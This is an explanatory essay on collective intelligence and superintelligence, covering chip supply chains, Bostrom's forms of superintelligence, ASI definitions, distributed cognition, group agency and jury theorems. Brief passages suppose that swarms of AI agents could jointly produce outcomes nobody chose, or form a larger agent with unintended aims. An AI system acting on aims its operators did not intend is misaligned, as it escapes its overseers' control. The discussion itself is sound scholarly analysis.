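# Civilizational-scale cognition and AI forecasting

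## What civilizational-scale cognition means

Civilizational-scale cognition is the idea that a very large collective can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. The collective may be a research field, a national economy or the whole of humanity, and it may include AI systems as well as people. It is the largest case of collective intelligence, which is the ability of a group of any size to solve problems, make judgments or discover things. That ability is measured by what the group produces as a whole.

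Computer chips are a good example, because nobody knows how to make one from start to finish. A chip begins as silicon, which a manufacturer refines and grows into a large, nearly perfect crystal. According to *Computer creation and supply chains*, a set of University of Illinois course notes, the process is widely understood but so sensitive to detail that only a few companies have mastered it. Five of them, in Japan, Taiwan, Germany and Korea, supply most of the world. Other people design the circuits. *The Semiconductor Ecosystem* (Blank, 2022) estimates that this takes a large engineering team two to three years, and that the team depends on specialised design software from three dominant vendors.

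A factory then prints the design onto the silicon, layer by layer, by shining light onto a mask that carries the pattern. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. The machine took 17 years to develop, according to MIT Technology Review's *How ASML took over the chipmaking chessboard* (2024). ASML in turn coordinates thousands of specialised suppliers, and its lead depends on thousands of interdependent technologies in several countries, according to the news site Silicon Canals.

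An engineer can understand all of this in outline, but carrying it out is harder, and only partly because there is so much to learn. If rivals with the same textbooks cannot match five crystal growers, some of the knowledge probably lies in those firms' working practices. The industry copes by using hand-over points, such as a wafer of stated purity or a pattern on a mask, so the designer needs to know what the crystal grower delivers but not how it is made.

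### Three claims under one name

People say that "the chip industry knows how to make a chip", and the sentence can mean at least three things.

The most modest reading, the performance claim, is that a collective produces something no individual could. The stronger system claim is that the collective forms one information-processing system, which takes in information, passes it between its parts and produces a result that depends on the whole. The agency claim is that the collective has beliefs and aims of its own, which explain its behaviour better than a member-by-member account does.

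These claims can come apart. Suppose that ten thousand people each search their own square of seabed for a wreck. They will find it sooner than one diver would, and nobody would call them a single mind; they need not even speak to one another. A committee, on the other hand, may hold official views and pursue a policy for years while doing worse than its ablest member. Agency does seem to require some degree of system, since a collective cannot act on an aim if no information about its situation reaches the point of decision. The reverse does not follow. A market moves information among millions of buyers and sellers and has no evident goal. (Whether any institution or network really is an agent is a long dispute in its own right.)

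The two claims also need different evidence. Comparing results is enough to test the performance claim, but testing the system claim requires tracing how information moves and whether the outcome depends on it. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) conflates the two claims when it describes human intelligence as "already a collective property, not an individual one" and attributes each earlier leap to "a new, socially aggregated unit of cognition". The fact that people achieve more in larger and better organised societies is good evidence for the performance claim, but calling the society a *unit* of cognition is a system claim, which needs its own argument.

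### From the noosphere to the global brain

People have been joining these claims for about a century. In the 1920s the Jesuit priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin began to write of a noosphere (from the Greek word for mind), a sphere of human thought above the sphere of animal life. It consisted of the interaction of minds, and he expected it to grow more unified and more aware as humanity organised itself, until it reached a final state of consciousness, the Omega Point, which he took to be the goal of history. The geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky adopted the word for the third phase of the Earth's development, after inanimate matter and life, in which human reason becomes a geological force.

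The core of Vernadsky's version is testable, because a geochemist can measure what human activity does to rock, water and air, though it concerns the effects of thinking more than thinking itself. By contrast, it is hard to name an observation that would count against the Omega Point.

Later writers replaced the spirit in Teilhard's account with telecommunications. Peter Russell coined the term "global brain" in a 1982 book, and the Brussels cyberneticist Francis Heylighen developed the idea into a research programme. On this view, the Internet ties people and machines into one information-processing system. Web pages act as neurons and hyperlinks as synapses, and information spreads along the links much as activation spreads through a brain. In 1996 Heylighen and Johan Bollen proposed algorithms meant to make the web collectively intelligent, and in 2012 an institute opened in Brussels to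 develop a mathematical theory of how information propagates across it.

Much of that can be tested. An experimenter can check whether a network with such algorithms finds and combines information better than the same network without them, or measure how much of a message survives a long chain of links. Teilhard's stronger claim, that the planet acquires a consciousness of its own, has no comparable test.

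In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) considered a later version of the idea, that the Internet might one day "wake up". He found a spontaneous awakening less plausible than a gradual one, in which many people improve search, data formats and software agents over many years until one last ingredient turns the result into a unified intelligence. He noted that the gradual version is hard to tell apart from building a general AI on purpose.

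### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly outperforms the best current human minds across many very general domains. He describes three forms. One of them, speed superintelligence, can do everything a human mind can, but several orders of magnitude faster. His example is a software emulation of a human brain. Running at 10,000 times the speed of the original, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

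A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. Bostrom explains the idea by comparing humans with other animals. Elephants and whales may have more raw computing power than people do, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies, yet none of them has complex structured language. Neither speed nor numbers fully explains this gap, so something in the architecture of the human brain must matter, and another mind could conceivably surpass humans by a similar margin.

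Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Firms, work teams, academic communities and humankind are already collective intelligences, and a collective superintelligence differs from them only in how much better it performs. He sets the threshold relative to the early twenty-first century. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, and on that count alone he regards present-day humanity as close to superintelligent by a Pleistocene standard. Language, and perhaps writing and printing, may each have improved collective intelligence so much that another improvement of that size today would produce a superintelligence. A 50% larger population or a better format for scientific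 conferences would not be enough. Corporations also fall short, as AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* explains, although they are strong examples of ordinary collective intelligence.

Integration also comes in degrees. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with today's communication technology and a million times today's population. If one person in 10 billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. It would be a loosely integrated collective superintelligence. If coordination kept improving, its inhabitants might gradually merge into something more like one large mind, and the collective superintelligence would gradually become a quality superintelligence.

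The MegaEarth arithmetic assumes that discovery keeps pace with the number of able people. A commenter under *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, disputed this. By the commenter's count, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, which the commenter attributed to a scientific community's inability to take in most of what it produces. Others replied that earlier scientists had picked the easier problems. The comment doesn't include the data behind the count, so it is weak evidence. If attention is the bottleneck, the work of most of MegaEarth's 700,000 would go unread, whereas if the problems get harder, all of them would be useful but each advance would take more work.

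Bostrom expects collectives to do best on problems that break into parts people can solve in parallel and check separately, such as building chips or space shuttles. He doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce an equivalent of *In Search of Lost Time*. A quality superintelligence might solve a problem that no number of ordinary humans could, if its parts all depend on each other and can't be checked separately.

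### Better than which individual?

To say that a group outperforms individuals leaves open which individuals, and under what conditions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, state the usual condition for collective intelligence as a formula:

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ

Each f is what one member produces alone on a given task, and "max" picks out the best of these. g is what the group produces. I is the interaction structure, meaning who sees whose work, in what order, and how the contributions become a joint answer. The inequality is called the best-member test, and it makes sense only if one can score the group and the individual on the same scale.

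Adding members or making them more capable does not guarantee that a group will pass the test. Li and colleagues point out that if the members never read one another's output, a group of n is equivalent to n separate individuals, however capable each may be. When they tried the test on Moltbook, a social platform with over two million AI agents, the group did worse than single leading models. Their definition also excludes groups with any hierarchy or protocol set in advance. That exclusion suits an open platform, but it would disqualify every firm and laboratory, so the general form of the test has to omit it.

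An invented example shows that whether a group outperforms its members can depend on whether it is compared with the average member or the best one. Ana, Ben and Chen each spend a day looking for faults in a design that contains 100 of them. Ana finds 60, Ben 40 and Chen 20, so the average is 40, and nobody reports a fault that isn't there. They then submit a joint list. If they include only faults that at least two of them found, the list has 45 entries, which is more than the average but well below Ana's 60. If they include every fault that anyone found, the list has 65, and the group passes the best-member test. The people and their findings are the same in both cases, and only I, here the rule for combining the findings, differs.

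But the list of 65 took three days of work. If Ana would have found 75 problems by working alone for three days, the group fails the equal-resource test, which compares it with one member who has the same total time, money or computation. The group would pass both tests if Ben and Chen understood parts of the design that Ana does not, so that the joint list reached 90 while Ana could not find more than 75 however long she looked.

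Which test matters depends on the decision. If the deadline is tomorrow, Ana's three days are too long, and 65 is the best result available. The equal-resource test matters to someone who pays by the hour.

*Superintelligence 5* similarly compares ten people with one person who works ten times as fast. The fast person can find a fact on the Internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel are only a little quicker than one. Groups also have to divide the task and spend time communicating. The post tentatively concludes that a comparable fast mind can do anything a collective can, at least as well. Diversity of knowledge is the obvious exception, though the post argues that one fast system could adopt varied approaches at different times. This is easier to believe of software than of a person like Ana, who can't adopt Chen's training at will.

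Nobody can run the equal-resource test on people at the scale of a civilization, because no engineer can work for a hundred thousand years. The test becomes practical with AI, because the same amount of computing can run one copy of a system for a long time or many copies for a short time.

Both tests leave out what civilization has already contributed to Ana's abilities. Even when she works "alone", she has her schooling, reference books and software, all of which came from other people. The comparison therefore measures only what her present colleagues add, which may well be the smaller contribution.

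### AI agents, AGI and the bar for ASI

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent might search the web, read what it finds, write a program, run it and correct the errors. The agents on Moltbook have a memory and cycle through browsing, posting and responding. Since an agent is software, its operator can copy it, including its memory, and run many copies at once, which an employer cannot do with a skilled engineer. A swarm is many agents that work in parallel and exchange messages or files.

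A common measure of AI agents is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would need, and the AI may take far less time. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of four hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person four hours.

Researchers use the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI) for more distant prospects, but define both in various ways. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use AGI for a system that reaches the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. This excludes programs such as AlphaGo, which excels only at the board game Go. Because current models already exceed people in many respects, they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks.

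Genewein and colleagues place ASI far above that level. Their ASI reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated human experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and accumulated knowledge of 2010. It does this on virtually all tasks of human interest, in at most a tenth of the time. With 20,000 experts, that means outperforming 200,000 person-years of work within about a year. They compare the size of the group to that of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. They also allow that a single ASI may consist of millions of interacting copies.

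The comparison fixes the technology at 2010 because people can do more with better tools and textbooks, so the human standard would otherwise change over time. In the extreme case, a human group could match any ASI by first building one and then giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to do that.

They considered another definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI once it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. They rejected it partly because it is stricter, perhaps much stricter, if people can use AI to keep adding value far into the superhuman range. The definition could also mislead readers into thinking that people would be obsolete in every sense, when people would still be needed to use the system for ends they find worthwhile, even if they could contribute no useful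 thinking.

The definition they kept is weakest on the human side of the comparison. They use "collective" to mean the best that a large, well-coordinated group from the whole of humanity could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best individual or through a group of the ideal size. Nobody has ever assembled such a group. The difficulty of meeting this standard depends on how much people gain from working in large numbers. If 20,000 coordinated experts can solve problems that are beyond 200, the standard is very high. If the gains level off early, an AI that beats one good department may be most of the way to meeting it.

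None of these definitions covers what a system is for. Alignment means making a system pursue the aims that the people responsible for it intend, and making a system more capable does not align it. Bostrom makes a related point by imagining a human organisation whose superbly coordinated knowledge workers can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, but get "a few key big-picture issues entirely wrong". The organisation neglects a risk to its own existence, grows explosively for a short while and collapses. By his definition, it could still be a collective superintelligence. Even if each agent in a swarm of AI agents does what its operator intended, their combined activity may lead to an outcome that no one chose.

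## Whether institutions and networks can think or act as agents

People who call some groups cognitive systems, and not merely effective teams, usually argue that cognition consists of taking in information, storing it, transforming it and using the result to guide behaviour. On this view, anything that does these things is a cognitive system, including some collectives.

The premise that anything performing the functions of thought is thinking comes from functionalism, a family of views in the philosophy of mind that classify a state as a memory or a belief by what it does, not what it is made of. If an alien with silicon nerves remembered appointments and argued about politics, few people would deny that it was thinking merely because its nerves were silicon. The claim that some collectives perform these functions is empirical, and the best-known evidence for it comes from a ship's bridge.

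### How a crew finds its position

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins observed navigators on a US Navy helicopter carrier and described them in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). Close to land, they fixed the ship's position every few minutes. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, pointed telescopic sights at landmarks and read off the direction of each in degrees. They telephoned the numbers to a recorder, who wrote them in a log. A plotter drew a line on the chart through each landmark at the reported angle. The ship had to lie somewhere on each line, so three lines should have met at its position. In practice they formed a small triangle, and a large one was a sign of an error. The plotter then projected the ship's course forward and chose landmarks for the next round.

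Hutchins regarded the cycle as one computation that ran through several people and their tools, and his approach became known as distributed cognition. A direction in the world became a number on a dial, then a spoken word, a log entry, an angle and a pencil line. The chart's makers had already done much of the geometry by drawing it so that a straight line represents a constant direction. An account of any one sailor's thinking would leave out most of the calculation.

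Once, as the ship came into harbour, it lost steam power and its gyrocompass failed. The sights now gave directions only relative to the bow. To get a true bearing, the crew had to add four numbers: the heading on the magnetic compass, a correction for the ship's own magnetism, a correction for the difference between magnetic and true north, and the relative bearing. That takes three additions per landmark, or nine for a fix from three landmarks. But the first three numbers are the same for every landmark while the ship holds its heading. Adding them once takes two additions, and adding each relative bearing takes three more, so five are enough. Hutchins documented how the plotter and the recorder tried various orders, forgot terms and eventually settled into a division of labour that used this shortcut, by his account before either of them understood it.

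This episode is better evidence for a system than the routine cycle is, because nobody designed the shortcut, while the routine was the work of generations of navigators. But it involves only one crew on one day, and each man had an ordinary reason for each step, because he was responding to the partial sum the other had just handed him.

### From a notebook to a group mind

Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a related argument about individuals in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, Inga wants to visit a museum, recalls its address and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries and trusts without checking. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto already believed the museum was at that address before he looked. They reason that being outside the head is no reason to exclude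 a process that would count as cognitive inside it.

The argument about Otto removes one objection to group cognition, that thinking can happen only inside the skull, but it doesn't show that groups have minds. The notebook extends Otto's mind, whereas the navigation cycle belongs to no particular person. Someone who accepts the argument could still hold that the four sailors on the bridge each have an extended mind but don't together form another thinker.

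Bryce Huebner tried to fill this gap in *Macrocognition* (2013). He pointed out that a human mind also consists of specialised subsystems, none of which understands the whole problem, and that integration makes them one mind. If people and tools are similarly integrated, each adjusting to the others' output, it is hard to see why they shouldn't also form a cognitive system. But Huebner advised against positing collective mental states where a group merely carries out the plans of a few powerful people, or where its behaviour follows from simple rules that each member obeys. This excludes a firm that executes its founder's instructions and a crowd leaving a stadium, but the navigators are a much better candidate.

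### The objection that individuals explain everything

Robert Rupert argued in the journal *Episteme* in 2005 that group mental states are not needed to explain what groups do. Each step on a ship's bridge can be explained by what one sailor saw, believed and did, together with some marks on paper that matter only because sailors read them. Once these individual explanations are complete, attributing a further belief to the crew explains nothing more.

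Defenders of group minds reply that the same reasoning would rule out the plotter's mind, because neurons account for every movement of his pencil. The reply has some force, but individual psychology has justified itself by finding detailed regularities, and a science of group minds would need to find its own, which it mostly hasn't. Rupert had made this point against counting Otto's notebook as part of his memory. Human memory shows regularities that notebooks lack, such as people remembering a word better if they produced it themselves.

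Kirk Ludwig argued in *Noûs* in 2007 that when people say "we pushed the car", they mean that each of them contributed to pushing it, and they don't mention an additional pusher. In later work he extended the analysis to institutions. A spokesman's words count as the company's announcement because people accept that his role is to make announcements for it. If Ludwig is right, nobody can infer that groups have minds from phrases like "the ministry believes". But his analysis doesn't rule out group minds, because what people mean by a sentence doesn't determine whether a ministry has a mind.

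The defenders would have a better answer to Rupert if they could find a group whose position on some question differs, for a good reason, from that of most of its members.

### Three judges and two premises

Christian List and Philip Pettit build such a case in *Group Agency* (2011) from a puzzle first described by legal scholars. Three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

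| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three judges reasons correctly, yet the majority holds that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it and that the defendant isn't liable. Together, these holdings contradict the law that all three judges accept. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

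If three judges answered both premise questions by tossing coins, the conflict would arise in 6 of 64 equally likely cases, or about 9 per cent. It can be much more common in larger groups. Suppose that 60 per cent of a very large assembly accept each premise, and that each member's views on the two are independent. Then only 36 per cent accept both, so the assembly almost always endorses each premise and rejects the conclusion.

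In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting rule meeting three conditions can always give a group a complete and consistent set of judgments when the propositions are logically connected like those in the court case. The rule must accept any consistent set of opinions from each member, give every member equal weight, and settle every proposition in the same way, using only the votes on that proposition.

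The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the premises and deducing the verdict from them. It then finds the defendant liable, although two of its three members think otherwise. Or it can vote only on liability, find for the defendant, and give up the claim to have decided both premises by majority. Its members might also take a provisional vote, notice the contradiction, and discuss which judgment to revise. In each case, the court's view on some question depends on more than its members' votes on that question.

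List and Pettit infer from this that a group that wants to be consistent needs attitudes of its own. People who answer an opinion poll don't need to be consistent as a group, because the poll commits them to nothing. But a court must give reasons that other courts can follow, and a company that bases next year's budget on this year's decisions will undermine itself if those decisions conflict. List and Pettit argue that such a group can be an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the capacity to act on both.

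This answers Rupert only in part. In the court that votes on premises, no member's opinion about liability explains the verdict, but anyone who knows the procedure and all the votes can work the verdict out. List and Pettit accept this. They claim that the group's attitudes depend on the members' attitudes taken together and can't be worked out one question at a time. But a spreadsheet could apply the same procedure, and nobody would call it an agent. The court must differ from the spreadsheet in what the group goes on to do with its judgments.

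### When a coarse model is accurate enough

Researchers who take a behavioural approach ask when treating a group as an agent yields correct predictions, and leave aside what the group believes. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) puts this approach in mathematical form using causal games, which are diagrams of who decides what and how each decision affects the others.

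Their models have two layers. The first consists of ordinary variables, which stand for events such as an action or a reward. The second consists of mechanisms, the rules that produce those events, and the mechanism for a decision is a policy. A decision-maker counts as an agent with a given goal if, whatever the other mechanisms are, it adopts a policy that maximises the expected value of that goal. This standard is called best response, and the framework allows others. Identifying an agent therefore requires knowing how its policy would change if the other mechanisms changed, not just observing what it does.

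A group has at least two models. The low-level model includes every member, while the high-level model replaces some or all of them with a single decision-maker. The high-level model is a valid abstraction of the low-level one if

P(τ(V); y) = P\*(V\*; ω(y))

V stands for the detailed variables, V\* for the coarse ones, and y for a change to the low-level mechanisms. The map τ translates detailed outcomes into coarse ones, and ω translates y into a change to the coarse model. P and P\* are the probabilities that the two models assign. Changing the detailed model and then summarising the outcome must give the same answer as translating the change and applying it to the coarse model. This must hold for every change that ω covers, including no change.

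The main worked example is an actor-critic program, a common design in machine learning. The actor chooses an action, and the critic predicts how much reward the action will bring. The actor tries to get a high prediction and the critic tries to predict accurately, so neither is trying to obtain reward.

Suppose action 1 leads to a good state 30 per cent of the time and action 2 does so 80 per cent of the time. The chance of reward is 0.9 in the good state and 0.2 otherwise. An accurate critic predicts 0.41 for action 1 and 0.76 for action 2, so the actor takes action 2. Swapping the two percentages swaps the predictions, and the actor switches to action 1. A single agent that wanted reward would do the same. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this match holds for every setting of these probabilities, which makes the one-agent model a valid abstraction. It also resolves the puzzle that a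 standard graphical test finds no incentive to influence the state in either the actor or the critic, although the program as a whole plainly has one. The proof assumes the critic's predictions are exactly right, so the one-agent model may be only approximately correct during training, when they are not.

Members who share a goal do not automatically form an agent. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1, and both receive 1 point if they both choose 0, 2 points if they both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. Once both have settled on 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can stay there indefinitely. A single agent that controlled both choices would always pick 1 for both. The pair becomes equivalent to that agent only if each player chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt.

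#### What the voting simulation found

Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely a country resembles a single agent under different voting systems. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen wants some pollution because of what it makes possible, but dislikes high levels at home and worldwide. Every country votes on its pollution level, and the simulation finds the point at which nobody gains by changing their vote. The researchers then altered the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and trained a neural network to convert those changes into a change in the country's preferences. If a country is close to being an agent, this coarse model should predict how much it pollutes after the change.

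They compared the model's errors on 500 new cases with those of a baseline that always predicted the original pollution level. When each country adopted its median vote, the model's error was 0.142, about 89 per cent lower than the baseline's 1.248. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves system, which uses payments to make honest voting worthwhile and maximises the citizens' total benefit, the model's error was 95 per cent lower than the baseline's. When each country picked a citizen at random and followed that person's wishes, the model's error was about 9 per cent higher.

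The 95 per cent result is mainly a check on the method. The sum of the citizens' preferences has the same mathematical form as one citizen's, so the country is an agent by construction under that system. The result for median voting is more informative because nothing guaranteed it, but the simulated citizens draw their preferences from the same narrow ranges. A country divided into two hostile camps would be a harder test, since a small shift in opinion could move the median from one camp to the other. Under a random dictator, the country behaves exactly like an agent in any single draw, because it follows the dictator's preferences, but its aims do not persist from one draw to the next.

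#### Goals that fit anything

An old weakness of behavioural tests is that everything counts as an agent if the modeller may choose any goal. For example, a stone perfectly maximises a goal that gives every outcome the same score, and this description can't be wrong because it makes no predictions.

Jørgensen and colleagues respond by defining a non-trivial agent as one whose policy differs between at least two sets of circumstances. This definition excludes the stone but still admits a system that changes its policy haphazardly, because the constant goal fits haphazard behaviour just as well. To exclude such systems, the modeller must also restrict the goals in advance, as the voting study did by giving countries the same form of preferences as citizens.

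Under this definition, if no member of a group ever changes its policy in response to changes elsewhere, and the coarse model keeps all the information on which the group acts, then the group isn't a non-trivial agent either. The first condition holds for a chain of fixed programs but not for agents that learn from one another, so this result can't rule out that such agents form a larger agent with unintended aims.

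This account weakens Rupert's objection without defeating it. A valid high-level model makes no false predictions about the changes it covers and can be far easier to use than a model of every citizen, so it helps explain what the group does. Yet the low-level model predicts everything that the high-level one does, so anyone who thinks that only the most detailed account describes what exists can treat the group agent as a convenient shorthand. That disagreement doesn't affect forecasts of what the group will do. A greater practical difficulty is that the test depends on interventions, and nobody can rerun a ministry with different officials to see whether it would still pursue the same policy.

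### Bureaucracies, markets and corporations

Some writers have described existing institutions as artificial intelligences. Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, argues that people invented all three to process more information than an individual mind can handle. These systems are reductionist, because they represent a varied world in a narrow format such as digits, prices or boxes on a form. They are also correlative, meaning they detect patterns without understanding causes. A market prices wheat or a Rembrandt without a theory of why people want either. A junior official likewise checks whether an application matches the rules, though senior officials may add some understanding of their own.

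This is a claim about a system, not about agency. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* makes a similar comparison in the other direction, likening large AI models to markets and state bureaucracies because they all reorganise information that people have produced. On that view, the likeness gives at least as much reason to think of an AI model as a social institution as to think of an institution as a mind.

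Danzig also holds that people tend to call a system intelligent only while they don't understand how it works, and dismiss it as "just computation" once they do. This seems right about how people use the word, but it would be awkward as part of a definition, because an institution would then become less intelligent whenever someone explained it well. His claim that machines match patterns while only humans form concepts dates from January 2022 and is now outdated. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI results that include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check.

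The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) considers the risk of a takeover by intelligent robots very small, but argues that humans already share the planet with artificial agents, namely corporations, and need to work out the rights and responsibilities of both. If he is right, it might seem to follow that humanity has lived with superintelligence for centuries and has coped.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, rejects that conclusion in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. Like Bostrom, he grants that large groups excel at work that many people can do in parallel. On other tasks, he rates corporations no higher than a very able human. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have chosen its best employee at the board game Go to play for it, but thousands of colleagues would have done little to improve that person's play. Companies also think no faster than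 their staff, since adding people doesn't speed up any one train of thought. Outsiders can often see a better way for a company to reach its goals than the one it has chosen, which shouldn't happen with a superintelligence.

Danzig, Kuipers and Yudkowsky contradict one another less than their titles suggest. A corporation could process information as a system and pursue aims as an agent while remaining far below superintelligence. Yudkowsky's argument undermines the reassuring analogy between corporations and superintelligence, because experience with slow, often outwitted agents is a poor guide to fast agents that are rarely outwitted. His argument applies most clearly to companies in which people do the thinking. If AI agents did much of the work, human speed would no longer be the limit, and Arbital's comparison would need revising.

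### Whether a group could be conscious

None of these arguments shows that a group is phenomenally conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that group. An actor-critic program can count as an agent without anyone supposing that it feels its rewards. *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (Schwitzgebel 2014) makes the best-known argument for group consciousness. Materialism here is the view that people are conscious because of how their matter is organised, with no immaterial soul involved.

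Schwitzgebel begins with claims that most materialists would accept, that rabbits are conscious and that aliens who talk, joke and write philosophy as humans do presumably would be too. He then imagines squid-like aliens whose thinking is spread over detachable limbs that communicate by light, and woolly aliens whose heads contain ten million cooperating insects in place of neurons. If these aliens behave like people, gaps between their parts seem a poor reason to deny them consciousness, and a country's parts have gaps between them too.

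Schwitzgebel still has to show that the United States has whatever makes brains special. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, for a total of 10¹⁴. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in an eye. If 1/300 of the stimulation of those cells counts as information from other people, the total is again 10¹⁴. This estimate is generous, because viewers attend to hardly any of that stimulation, though Schwitzgebel notes that something similar holds for signals between neurons. Quantity alone wouldn't be enough, but he adds that the country pursues goals, responds to threats, monitors itself through bodies such as the Census Bureau, and states its position to other countries. In his view, it does these things at least as intelligently as a small mammal.

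One objection to group consciousness is that a conscious being can't have conscious parts. Schwitzgebel finds this arbitrary and shows that it has strange consequences. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi holds that where one integrated system contains another, only the one that integrates the most information is conscious. On this view, a sufficiently large and complicated election could extinguish every voter's consciousness once one more postal ballot made it integrate more information than any voter does, without changing how any voter behaves.

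Other critics point to the country's internal organisation. Andy Clark has argued that consciousness depends on fast, high-bandwidth synchrony between neurons, which a country lacks. Schwitzgebel answers that this would also exclude an alien who thought slowly but otherwise behaved as people do. David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the idea, that the country's abilities come mostly from the abilities of its citizens, and only slightly from the relations between them. This seems the more promising objection, because a citizen can do far more alone than a neuron can. The reply is that much of a rabbit's cognitive work may also take place inside subsystems, which pass their results to the rest of the brain. Whether the two cases are alike is partly an empirical question, and nobody has measured how much of a nation's ability comes from its citizens and how much from the relations between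 them.

In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, Kammerer (2015) proposes a more refined ban on conscious parts. It rules out consciousness in a group only when the group's conscious members stand in a particular functional relation to the group. In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel (2016) doubts that the principle rules out every existing group. He also objects that it makes a group's consciousness depend on the internal details of its members, and that it seems designed to reach the desired answer.

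Schwitzgebel isn't sure whether he has given grounds for believing that the United States is conscious or challenged materialists to produce a principled criterion that excludes it. He also allows that the lesson may be to distrust any theory of mind that claims to cover every possible being.

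## Mathematical conditions for groups to outperform individuals

A group can outperform its members without being conscious or having aims of its own. Several mathematical results give conditions for this, but each depends on assumptions that real groups often violate.

### Majority votes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. He assumed that every voter has the same probability p of being right, that p is above one half, and that the voters are independent, so one voter's being right has no bearing on whether another is. Under these assumptions, his jury theorem shows that the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and that its chance of being right approaches certainty. For an odd number n of voters, that chance is

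P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The sum runs over every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right.

| Accuracy of each voter | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75.3% | 97.9% |
| 40% | 24.7% | 2.1% |

If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, then by the same arithmetic the majority of a large group is almost always wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in *Jury Theorems* that such voters could do better by reversing all their judgments. But they would first have to learn that they are usually wrong, which is difficult on questions whose answers nobody can check.

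The assumption of equal accuracy matters too. Suppose an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time votes with two people who are right 60 per cent of the time. The majority is right only 79 per cent of the time, so the group fails the best-member test. It would take about forty independent voters with 60 per cent accuracy to match the expert. Weighting votes by accuracy helps, but in the group of three the ideal weights let the expert overrule the others. If each new voter is sufficiently worse than the last, the majority's accuracy can fall towards 50 per cent as the group grows.

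Independence is the hardest condition to meet, and a secret ballot doesn't guarantee it. Jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same witnesses, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes how such common causes make their errors coincide. Suppose the evidence is sound in 90 per cent of cases and misleading in the other 10 per cent. Each juror is right 70 per cent of the time when the evidence is sound and 30 per cent when it is misleading. A single juror is then right in 66 per cent of cases. An enormous jury is right in 90 per cent and can't do better, because it goes wrong whenever the evidence is misleading.

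Copying has a similar effect. In one model that Dietrich and Spiekermann describe, each voter follows an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise votes independently. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy still approaches 100 per cent if that probability is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the chance that an independent vote is correct. When everyone, including the leader, is 60 per cent accurate, the threshold is one in six. Above it, the majority in a very large group is wrong whenever the leader is, so the group is no more accurate than the leader.

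### Averages and diversity

When the answer is a number, a group can average its members' estimates. The economist Scott Page popularised an equation for this case, the diversity prediction theorem:

(c − t)² = (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − t)² − (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − c)²

Here t is the true value, each s is one person's estimate, and c is the average of the estimates. The collective squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the estimates, which is their average squared distance from c. This is an algebraic identity, so it holds whether or not the estimates are accurate or independent.

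Suppose three people guess the weight of a 100 kg crate as 90, 102 and 120 kg. Their squared errors are 100, 4 and 400, which average 168. The mean guess is 104, and the squared distances from it are 196, 4 and 256, which average 152. The collective squared error is therefore 168 − 152 = 16. This is far smaller than the average individual squared error, but larger than the squared error of 4 for the person who guessed 102.

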